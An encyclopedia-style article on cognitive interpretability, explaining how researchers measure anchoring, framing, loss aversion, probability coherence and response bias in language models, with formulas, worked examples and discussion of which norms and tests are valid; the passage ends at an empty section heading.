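# Cognitive interpretability: explaining the behaviour of language models by cognitive biases

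## Cognitive biases, language models and the idea of cognitive interpretability

Cognitive interpretability uses the concepts and methods of cognitive science to explain the behaviour of artificial intelligence systems, especially large language models. Researchers vary the questions they give a model, record its answers and infer the process that produced them, roughly as psychologists study a person whose brain they cannot look inside. Many of the concepts they borrow are cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgments from a stated standard in a predictable direction. Psychologists had described many of these biases in people long before language models existed.

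One of these is anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, put factual questions with numerical answers to several models. The prompt first reported the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true answer was higher or lower. In one version that number was the true answer multiplied by 1.5, in another the true answer divided by 1.5. Jhang then compared the gap between the two estimates with the gap between the two numbers, on a logarithmic scale:

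index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

An index of 0 means the number made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the numbers did. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged about 0.946. If the true answer is 100, the two numbers are 150 and 67. At an index of 0.946, the estimate after 150 is more than twice the estimate after 67. The larger gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, averaged 0.039, at which the two estimates differ by about 3%.

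Saying that Qwen3-8B "has anchoring bias" and gpt-oss-120b does not could mean several things. It could simply restate the averages, or it could mean that Qwen3-8B reaches its estimates in a particular way, that its training left it with a certain habit, or that something inside it produces the effect. The experiment gives direct evidence only about the averages, and even those depend on how Jhang asked. When Jhang requested five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.338 and gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.197.

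### The heuristics-and-biases tradition

The vocabulary of cognitive biases comes mostly from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described three heuristics, simple rules for reaching a judgment that ignore part of the information. With representativeness, people judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles the class. With availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With adjustment from an anchor, they start from a value already at hand and correct it. Tversky and Kahneman thought these rules saved effort and usually worked, but led to predictable errors.

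Tversky and Kahneman illustrated the difference between a heuristic and a bias with the way people judge distance. People rely partly on how sharply they see an object, which is sensible because distant objects look blurrier. But this rule makes them overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. The rule is the heuristic and the resulting errors are the bias. Someone who had only a list of the misjudged distances would see the bias but would still have to work out the rule. A researcher with a table of a language model's answers is in much the same position.

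The best-known human experiment on anchoring used a wheel of fortune. Participants saw it stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) reports that the median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these respondents, 72% chose the certain option. Saving 200 of the 600 also means that 400 die, but preferences reversed when Tversky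 and Kahneman described the same programmes in terms of deaths.

The third example, from research on reasoning, is the content effect, which psychologists also call belief bias. It is the influence of a conclusion's plausibility on judgments of whether an argument is logically valid. The argument "all birds lay eggs; penguins lay eggs; therefore penguins are birds" is invalid, which becomes obvious when "crocodiles" replaces "penguins", although the form is the same. People accept arguments more readily when they agree with the conclusion. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, cite this finding from the early 1980s alongside a 2024 experiment that found the same tendency in language models.

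Each example needs a norm, a standard for judging whether an answer is an error. The norm for content effects is logic, and the norm for framing is consistency between two descriptions of the same choice. The norm for anchoring is that a randomly drawn number carries no information about the United Nations. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether these are the right standards and how much labels such as "anchoring" explain.

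### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common method that splits "unhappiness" into the tokens "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each with an identifying number. The model turns each identifier into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal-related features if "baseball" came earlier. Researchers call these intermediate values the model's internal activity, or activations.

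After the last layer the model has one score for each token in its vocabulary. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, use the standard name for this score, the logit. A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities. If *z*(*t*) is the logit of token *t*, then

*p*(*t*) = exp *z*(*t*) / Σ exp *z*(*u*), with the sum running over all tokens *u*.

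The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose the logit of the correct option on a multiple-choice question is 2 higher than that of the option that matches the anchor. The correct option is then about 7.4 times as probable. If an irrelevant number in the prompt reduces the difference to 1, the correct option is only about 2.7 times as probable. The model still gives the correct option, so someone who looked only at that answer would conclude that the number had no effect.

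To write more than one token, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers who have access to the probabilities can skip the picking and measure a bias in the whole distribution. Valencia-Clavijo did this with six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. He calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% on questions modelled on the United Nations one, took the probability-weighted average, and compared the averages after anchors of 10 and 65. The models' median shift was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in the human experiment. He points out that this comparison is loose because the human figure comes from one question and the models' figure from several.

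Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does. In pretraining, developers adjust them so that the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. They then train the model further on examples of following instructions, which is called instruction tuning, and usually add a stage that uses human raters' preferences to steer the outputs. A "base" model has had only the pretraining.

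Developers train many recent models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model computes its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can change the answer considerably. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which models chose between gambles. With a chain of thought, the models picked the option with the highest expected value almost every time. Without one, their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities at all. A statement about a model's biases should therefore specify whether the model reasoned first.

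### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full understanding of an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure it uses and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For example, a cash register solves the problem of addition. It might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or use another method, and it might be built from gears or transistors. Knowing how a system works at one level narrows the possibilities at the others but does not determine them.

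Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models, with a computational-level example based on the training objective. Pretraining rewards the prediction of likely text, so a model should do better when the correct output is a common string than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed this pattern. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary writing. This explains the pattern of errors by what GPT-4 was trained to do, without describing how it counts.

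Researchers study the algorithmic level with similarity judgments, an old method of cognitive psychology. They asked language models to rate how similar pairs of musical tones are. The ratings fell as the tones grew further apart and rose again when the tones were an octave apart, as human ratings do. A statistical technique that places similar items close together in space then arranged the tones along a helix, with each octave above the last. The helix summarises the ratings well, but it doesn't show whether the models compute with anything helix-shaped. Text about music contains plenty of information about octaves, and a model might reproduce the pattern from that.

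At the implementation level, researchers study the model's internal components. Owusu and colleagues rewrote anchoring questions as multiple-choice items and ranked the connections inside four Qwen and Llama models by how much each contributed to the anchor's influence on the answer.

Language models are odd subjects for this scheme, because so much about them is already public knowledge. Keller and Eisenmann note that engineers understand the hardware, that the software is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and that developers choose the training objective themselves. For all that, nobody can reliably predict from these facts what a large model will do. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, explain why the middle level stays empty. One can of course call the vectors the "representations" and the pass through the layers the "algorithm",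 but that description fits every model on every task and so tells us nothing about any of them. What is missing is an account of what the vectors stand for and what procedure the multiplications amount to. (The border between algorithm and implementation is also less clear in a neural network than in a cash register, as Ku and colleagues concede.)

### Where the term comes from

In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) introduced a method they named "Cognitive Interpretability" and described as "a middle ground" between benchmark tests and mechanistic interpretability. Benchmark tests score a model's successes and failures on a fixed set of questions, while mechanistic interpretability attempts to take a network apart into neurons and circuits (subsets of components and connections that reproduce a given behaviour). Their method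 uses only inputs and outputs, as a benchmark does, but its aim is closer to that of circuit analysis, since they wanted to identify the concepts and procedures that a prompt calls up in the model. They systematically varied the prompt, using sequences of coin flips, and looked for formal models that would predict the outputs.

One practical reason to want such a method was that the companies behind many leading models do not release the parameters, so outsiders can often study only the models' behaviour. Cognitive scientists have spent about seventy years inferring hidden processes from behaviour and have tools for doing so.

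The term has since widened in meaning. In December 2025 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a first workshop on the subject, and its organisers, CogInterp (2025), defined cognitive interpretability as the description of cognitive processes that lie between behavioural evaluation and mechanistic interpretability. By their definition, researchers in the field study how a model performs a task, as well as or instead of whether it can. CogInterp's *Call for Papers* invited behavioural accounts, processing accounts (which algorithms underlie the behaviour, and how the network implements them) and developmental accounts (how abilities emerge in training). The organisers welcomed tools that look inside the model, which Bigelow and colleagues had deliberately avoided. They also listed evaluations that make no claim about the processes behind the behaviour as potentially out of scope. This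 would probably have included a paper that only reported an anchoring index.

Machine psychology gives language models the experiments that psychologists designed for people. An early and much-cited example is Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz's work on GPT-3, a model from 2020. Valencia-Clavijo summarises their finding as human-like patterns on several tasks, together with weak reasoning and sensitivity to the conditions of the experiment. One of the human-like patterns was the "Linda" error, in which a person reads a character sketch of Linda and judges it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Work of this kind can meet its goal by showing whether a model answers as people do. Cognitive interpretability starts from the same data but must also explain what produced the answers. Human data may help with that explanation or may mislead, since two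 systems can make the same error for different reasons.

The levels-of-analysis programme of Ku and colleagues is broader. It sorts methods, from the analysis of training objectives down to interventions on single components, by the question each can answer. It includes both Bigelow and colleagues' method, which belongs at the algorithmic level with some borrowing from the computational, and the circuit analysis from which they distinguished their work. Someone could accept all of Marr's levels and still doubt that behaviour alone ever reveals the algorithmic one. That doubt would count against cognitive interpretability in its original sense, but not against the levels programme.

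### What "the model has bias X" can mean

These distinctions divide the remark about Qwen3-8B into four claims: about the model's answers, the process that produces them, their cause in training, and parts inside the model. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others without contradiction.

The claim about answers is that the model departs from a stated norm in a predictable direction on prompts of a stated sort. Jhang's averages support this for Qwen3-8B when the prompt asks for a single estimate. The claim is modest, but it does predict how the model will answer new questions of the same kind. Showing that a model lacks the bias is harder. The index was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, but preliminary screening had flagged that model as already able to recall the answers, and Jhang ran no formal anchoring test on it. Its low index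 may reflect good recall of facts and reveal little about how an irrelevant number would affect a real guess.

A claim about process goes further, to how the number shifts the model's estimates. The model may do something like what Tversky and Kahneman described, starting from the number and adjusting too little. It may instead treat the number as a hint, on the assumption that people seldom mention figures for no reason. Or "150" in the prompt may make nearby numbers more probable as continuations, without anything one would call estimation. All three processes would shift the estimates in the same direction, but their effects would differ under other conditions. If the model takes the number as a hint, the number should have less effect when the prompt attributes it to a random generator and more when the prompt attributes it to a reliable source. Jhang's design included both attributions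 with identical numbers, a contrast that can help distinguish between such processes.

The tendency to anchor could come from pretraining on text by people who themselves anchor, from pretraining on text in which the numbers near a question really are informative, or from later tuning that rewards attention to whatever the user mentions. The obvious first test is to compare a model before and after a stage of training, and the results so far are mixed. Owusu and colleagues measured how far an anchor moved the expected answer, as a share of the range of options. In Qwen2.5-7B, a high anchor moved it by 0.134 in the base version and by 0.202 in the instruction-tuned one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect fell from 0.042 to 0.023 after tuning, although low anchors had a stronger effect after tuning in both families. Instruction tuning alone does not explain anchoring, since both base models already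 showed it.

Finally, someone may mean that identifiable parts of the network produce the effect, so that intervening on those parts would change it. Owusu and colleagues found sets of connections that account for much of the anchor's influence. They describe these only as circuits for one measure, the model's preference between the correct option and the anchor's option when it answers. Even a complete list of the connections would not settle the claim about process. Someone would still have to work out whether the connections adjust from a starting value, use the anchor as a hint, or simply favour numbers that have just appeared.

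## What counts as a bias: the standard a model is held to

Researchers who test language models use at least three standards for deciding whether an answer is an error. The first is correctness, which requires the answer to obey logic or probability theory, or to pick the option with the highest expected value (the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability). The second is consistency, which requires a model to treat two versions of the same question alike. The third is likeness to people, for which researchers check whether the model makes the mistakes that people make.

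The same answers can count as biased by one of these standards and not by another. Suppose that in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem a model reverses the human pattern, taking the gamble when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the certain option when they are described as deaths. Both options save 200 people on average, so neither choice is a mistake about expected value. The model is still inconsistent, because its choice depends on the wording. Whether it has the framing effect depends on whether the term covers any effect of wording or only the human pattern.

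Tests of bias often mix standards. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) gives a "normative response" for each of nine biases. For framing, it is to ignore the surface wording, and for status quo bias, it is to switch whenever the alternative has higher expected utility. A model that fails the status quo test has chosen the option with lower expected utility, but a model could fail the framing test without miscalculating anything.

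### One question asked twice

Many bias tests use two versions of a question that differ in one element. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, gives an anchoring example in which the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. In the control version, the model chooses an allocation from eleven options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version adds a question before that choice: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" Nobody knows the right allocation, but the test works without one because it compares the model's two answers with each other.

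The bias score turns that comparison into a number between −1 and 1:

score = *k* × (|*a*₁ − *y*₁| − |*a*₂ − *y*₂|) / max(|*a*₁ − *y*₁|, |*a*₂ − *y*₂|)

Here *a*₁ is the control answer and *a*₂ the treatment answer. The reference points *y*₁ and *y*₂ vary from test to test and are usually zero. *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. For example, both reference points could be 90%, the option nearest the anchor. If a model answers 50% without the anchor and 70% with it, its distance from 90% falls from 40 points to 20, so its score is (40 − 20)/40 = 0.5.

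Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reused items from this benchmark with a simpler score. It is the shift in the average chosen option, divided by the largest shift the scale allows:

score = *k* × (mean treatment option − mean control option) / (number of options − 1)

Moving from 50% to 70% is a shift of two options out of a possible ten, so the same answers now score 0.2. The two formulas can also rank models differently. A second model that moves from 80% to 90% scores 1.0 on the first formula, because it has reached the reference point, but only 0.1 on the second. Neither formula is wrong, but an anchoring score of 0.4 in one study can't be compared with a score of 0.2 in another without checking how each was calculated.

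### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg and colleagues wrote a pair of templates for each of 30 biases, chosen mainly by how often management research mentions them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, filled in the templates five times per bias for each of 200 managerial scenarios, producing 30,000 tests. A manual check of 300 tests found three with flaws that could affect the result. The team then ran the tests on 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier. They reversed the order of the options in half the tests because models also tend to favour certain positions in a list.

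Malberg and colleagues report evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the models. That is true but easy to over-read. Eleven of the 30 average scores lie less than 0.1 from zero, and for many biases the models differ widely:

| Bias | Average score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Anchoring | 0.39 | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| Loss aversion | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
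| Conservatism (revising beliefs too little) | 0.03 | −0.44 | 0.60 |
| Status quo bias | −0.42 | −0.69 | 0.24 |

The framing effect is fairly general across these models. Some models revised their views too little and others too much, so conservatism looks absent on average. Most models preferred change, the reverse of the human status quo bias.

A low bias score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unbiased. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had one of the lowest average scores, 0.03, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. Averaging can also hide large inconsistencies, because positive and negative scores cancel out. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline program that picked options at random, and its average was 0.00. With the signs dropped before averaging, the program scored 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the language models, because unsigned averages count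 random noise as bias.

The loss-aversion test shows why the norm has to be right. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The model chooses between a sure gain of *a* and a coin toss that either pays λ*a* or loses *a*. Malberg and colleagues set λ above 2 and describe the coin toss as more profitable in expectation. But by their formula, the toss is worth (λ − 1)*a*/2 on average, which is more than *a* only if λ is above 3. At λ = 2.5 it is worth 0.75*a*, so a model that took the sure gain would be maximising expected value, but the test would record it as loss-averse. How often this happens depends on the values of λ in the dataset.

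### Checking a model against itself

Probability judgments allow a test that needs no correct answer and no human comparison. If a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 40%, it has contradicted itself whatever the weather does. The quantity to check is

P(A) + P(not A) − 1,

which should be 0 and here is 0.1. Judgments that pass such checks are coherent. They may still be inaccurate: 60% heads and 40% tails is a coherent opinion about a fair coin. This particular check is also rather easy to pass, since a model that answered 50% to every question would never fail it.

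Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used a set of such identities, some of which the model that always answers 50% violates. That model satisfies P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, but it violates P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0, because its answers give 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, with a separate question for each combination. For instance, they asked for the probability that a randomly selected day in England in 2025 would be rainy, cold, or both.

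The errors grew with the surplus of plus terms over minus terms in the identity, as they do in people. This would happen if something pulled every judgment part of the way towards 50%, because the pulls cancel only when the numbers of plus and minus terms are equal. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones from the same developer, but none was fully coherent.

Recent models pass the simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them, and for every one the probabilities of all the alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. Potash's main test was harder. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and each source is either careful or careless. The model can judge from track records which kind a source is. The correct probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114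 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so overall the chance is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked each model for all these probabilities in separate conversations. A model passes the test if its direct answer about the plant matches the figure that follows from its other answers, even if all of its answers are wrong.

The average mismatch was under 2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, it was 0.37 on the log-odds scale, or roughly 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate persistent contradictions from answers that vary with the wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average mismatch, 0.26 on the same scale, but most of GLM's varied with the wording, while much of Gemini's persisted.

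Even the persistent part of the incoherence mostly varied from item to item. Overall, Haiku's direct answers tended to be slightly too high relative to its other answers, and Gemini's slightly too low. Much of this incoherence has no predictable direction, so it is error but not bias. It is still useful to know about, because in every model the answers with larger mismatches were further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

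### Human errors and other errors

Binz and Schulz (2023) recorded separately whether GPT-3's answers were correct and whether they were human-like. The distinction matters because a model can answer wrongly on a test of human bias without showing the bias. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) applied the same scheme to seven models and twelve classic problems, each asked ten times. GPT-3.5 gave the typical human error in 21.7% of its answers and made some other error in about 44%. For GPT-4 the figures were 4.2% and 15%. Psychologists had reworded some of the problems to make them easier for people, but the reworded versions mostly didn't help the models.

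Whether a response counts as human-like is partly a judgment call. One of the problems Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave to models was the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. Llama 2 7B explained that staying would lose and switching would win, then concluded that switching made no difference. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi classed this response as not human-like. That label fits the reasoning, but it fits the answer less clearly, because many people also say that switching makes no difference, though for other reasons.

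In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested successive generations of language models on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's summary, the smallest models mostly gave odd answers, larger ones gave the tempting answer, and GPT-4 was overwhelmingly correct. On these tasks, the human-like error was a stage that models passed through, because a model has to understand the question fairly well before it can make that error.

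In 2026, Kraishan tested seven models from four developers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 of Malberg and colleagues' items, five for each of six biases. All seven showed anchoring. The average score was 0.163, which on an eleven-option scale means that the anchor moved the answer by about 16 percentage points. Framing averaged −0.336, so the wording had a large effect, but in the opposite direction from its effect on people. This result counts as a large framing bias if the standard is consistency, but not as a framing bias if the standard is likeness to people.

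Malberg and colleagues had found a framing score of 0.41 with items from the same pool. Kraishan used newer models, different scoring and only five items, and we can't tell from the data which of these reversed the sign. Loss aversion was also reversed, at −0.586, though scores varied so much between items that the uncertainty interval runs from −0.914 to 0.031. Kraishan suggests that training may have taught the models to maximise expected value. That would explain a preference for the coin toss where λ is above 3, but not where it is lower.

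Jhang also found that newer models show the reverse of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. When Jhang disclosed an outcome to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and told them to set it aside, they gave it a lower probability on average than when they hadn't seen it. Jhang also cites a 2026 study of the conjunction rule, which the Linda problem tests. GPT-5 broke the rule in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

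More reasoning did not reliably help. The reasoning models Kraishan tested had slightly larger biases than matched models without reasoning, but the difference of 0.031 was small enough to be chance. Most of them used fewer than 2,000 reasoning tokens per question. But Potash also found no link between reasoning length and coherence, in an experiment where one model averaged nearly 17,000 tokens per answer.

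### The narrow-norms dispute

All these tests rely on the researcher having chosen the right standard. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued for years that Kahneman and Tversky often chose the wrong one. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) uses the Linda problem as its main example. Tversky and Kahneman judged answers by the conjunction rule, under which "bank teller and feminist" can't be more probable than "bank teller", because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

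Gigerenzer objects to this norm on two grounds. First, some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, so it wouldn't apply to whether one person, Linda, is a bank teller. Second, the norm ignores what the words mean in context. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English. And in studies Gigerenzer cites, 20 to 50% of participants who saw "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" took the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. On that reading, choosing the longer description breaks no rule. When researchers asked about frequencies instead (how many out of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers?), the share of people who broke the rule fell from about 85% to 20% or less.

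Kahneman and Tversky defended their norm in the same year. As Gigerenzer reports their case, they pointed out that most people do respect the rule when asked whether someone is more likely to die within a week or within a year. They had also replaced the word "probable" with bets on a dice game, and violations remained fairly common. Judgments of frequency, they added, can be badly biased too. Gigerenzer accepted this last point but thought it missed the issue, which was to explain when people go wrong and why. (The other half of his complaint, that labels such as "representativeness" are too vague to explain anything, is a separate matter.)

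Only some of these objections are easy to meet for language models. Zhu and Griffiths's weather questions concern a randomly selected day, so they are about frequencies, and even a strict frequentist could accept the norm. The objection about single events still applies to their political questions, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by 2025. Both sets of questions required a number between 0 and 1, which leaves little room for reading "probable" as "plausible".

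Ambiguity can also affect a coherence test. Some of Potash's items give only verbal evidence, such as a source being "usually" right. A model might reasonably take "usually" to mean 70% in one conversation and 80% in another, so its answers could be incoherent together even though each is defensible. For most of the models, mismatches were larger on the verbal items. But DeepSeek V4-Pro's persistent mismatches were, if anything, larger on items that stated every number, where ambiguous wording can't excuse them.

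### Is it an error to use a number in the prompt?

Anchoring seems to have the safest norm of all, but the norm applies only if whoever is answering knows that the number is irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the wheel of fortune produce it. In the budget question, the benchmark's software generated the 87, but the prompt doesn't mention this. A manager whose colleague asked "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" could reasonably conclude that 87% was not an absurd figure. A language model has, if anything, more reason to conclude this, because it learned from text in which the numbers near a question usually bear on the answer. Kraishan argues that the two versions of each item carry the same decision-relevant information. That is true for someone who knows how the benchmark works, but the model has only the prompt.

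How far should a hint move an estimate? Suppose a model has its own guess and a number from elsewhere, and that both have independent, roughly normal errors on a logarithmic scale. The standard statistical answer is to average the two, giving the number a weight of

*w* = (variance of own error) / (variance of own error + variance of the number's error).

If the model did this, Jhang's anchoring index would equal *w*. The number in Jhang's prompt was random, so it carried no information about the answer and the right weight was 0. Qwen3-8B's index was 0.946. With an informative number, that index would be appropriate if the model's own guess had about 17.5 times the variance of the number, which is conceivable for a small model with a good source.

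Qwen3-8B's result is an error by a standard that is hard to dispute, because the person asking wants an answer to this question and the prompt contained what the model needed to disregard the random number. Following every nearby number may well have become a habit because it works on most text, but that doesn't make this estimate right. Judging distance by sharpness is also useful in general, but it makes a hill look closer than it is on a clear day. A shift on the budget question, by contrast, may not be an error at all.

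To measure whether a model takes the source into account, Jhang subtracted the index for the random numbers from the index for the same numbers attributed to a "reliable reference source". The models did not respond uniformly to the two labels, and the difference is hard to interpret because the numbers were equally wrong under both. A model that could answer from memory would be right to ignore the numbers but would look insensitive to sources, while a model that relied on the label would look sensible but give a worse estimate. A cleaner test would use questions the model can't answer from memory and hints with a stated margin of error. The researcher could then calculate the right index in advance, and it would be a value other than 0 or 1.

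## Whether a bias test measures the model or the test

Even with the right standard, a bias score can be misleading. A model may score high on a test of anchoring or risk-taking because it has the trait the test is meant to measure, or only because it tends to pick large numbers or the option labelled "B". A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale, one label or one position regardless of the question. Psychologists have studied it in people since around 1950.

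### Reliability and construct validity

A test is reliable if its results are consistent, for example across repetitions, rewordings, or questions meant to measure the same thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the difference with a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show the same number every time even though the robot has no pulse.

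Psychologists often summarise the consistency between a test's items with Cronbach's alpha. If a test has *k* items and the average correlation between pairs of items is *r*, then

α = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 give an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent. But alpha only shows that the answers are correlated, which could result from a shared trait or from a habit of agreeing with every item.

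Evidence of validity has to come from outside the test, and researchers disagree somewhat about what it has to show. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, an anchoring test is valid only if the model really has a tendency to anchor and that tendency causes the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores. The oldest account, by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, requires the scores to relate to other measurements as the theory of anchoring predicts. Freiesleben prefers this last account for language models because it doesn't require anyone to show that a human-like attribute exists inside the model.

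Many test developers offer none of these kinds of evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

### Trait and response bias in 56 models

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much of the difference between models' scores comes from response bias. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item personality questionnaire and a set of risk-taking scales and tasks, 29 instruments in all. They compared the results with existing data from 20,993 people on the personality questionnaire and 1,507 on the risk instruments.

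Their method relies on items that point in opposite directions. Neuroticism, roughly a tendency to worry and get upset, has forward items such as "I worry about things" and reverse items such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues write each answer as

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*,

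where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* the respondent's trait, *b* the response bias and *ε* noise. The sign *k* is 1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. With enough items the noise averages out, so the mean answer is *F* = *θ* + *b* on forward items and *R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b* on reverse items. Solving for the two unknowns gives

*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

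Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 4.0 on the reverse items of a five-point scale, whose midpoint is 3. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 4.0)/2 = 3.1, which is almost neutral, and its response bias is (4.2 + 4.0)/2 − 3 = 1.1. The forward items alone would give a trait estimate of 4.2, which suggests a very anxious model, while the reverse items alone would give 2.0 after the usual flipping of the scale, which suggests a calm one.

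The same reasoning gives a test for a whole group of respondents. Differences in trait push *F* and *R* in opposite directions, and differences in response bias push them in the same direction. The covariance of *F* and *R* is therefore the variance of *b* minus the variance of *θ*. On neuroticism, the correlation between *F* and *R* was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. The signs were the same on the other four traits. If *ρ* is this correlation, the share of the variation that comes from response bias is (1 + *ρ*)/2, or 84% for the models on neuroticism. Across the five traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

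These percentages describe differences between models, and a large share due to response bias does not by itself make a test worthless. If every model were equally and strongly agreeable, response bias would account for all the remaining differences even though the test had measured agreeableness well. Here, however, the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint for every trait. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation.

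Response bias also made poor tests look reliable. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On instruments with equal numbers of forward and reverse items, consistency fell to about zero. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse items correlated −0.95 with consistency in models and −0.41 in people. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten prompting conditions, and the correlation for models stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

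Larger models did not have much less response bias. Among the 46 open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the correlation between response bias and log model size was between −0.14 and −0.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included Claude models and GPT-5.4, had less response bias than the open ones. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to generalize much about proprietary models, and all ten date from spring 2026 or earlier.

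Nobody yet knows what causes this response bias. Training models to be agreeable to users does not explain it well, because that should push them all towards "yes", and some of the models leaned towards the low end of the scale. Random noise does not explain it either, because each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues did not test base models, so their data cannot show whether instruction tuning creates the bias.

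### From personality scales to anchoring and framing

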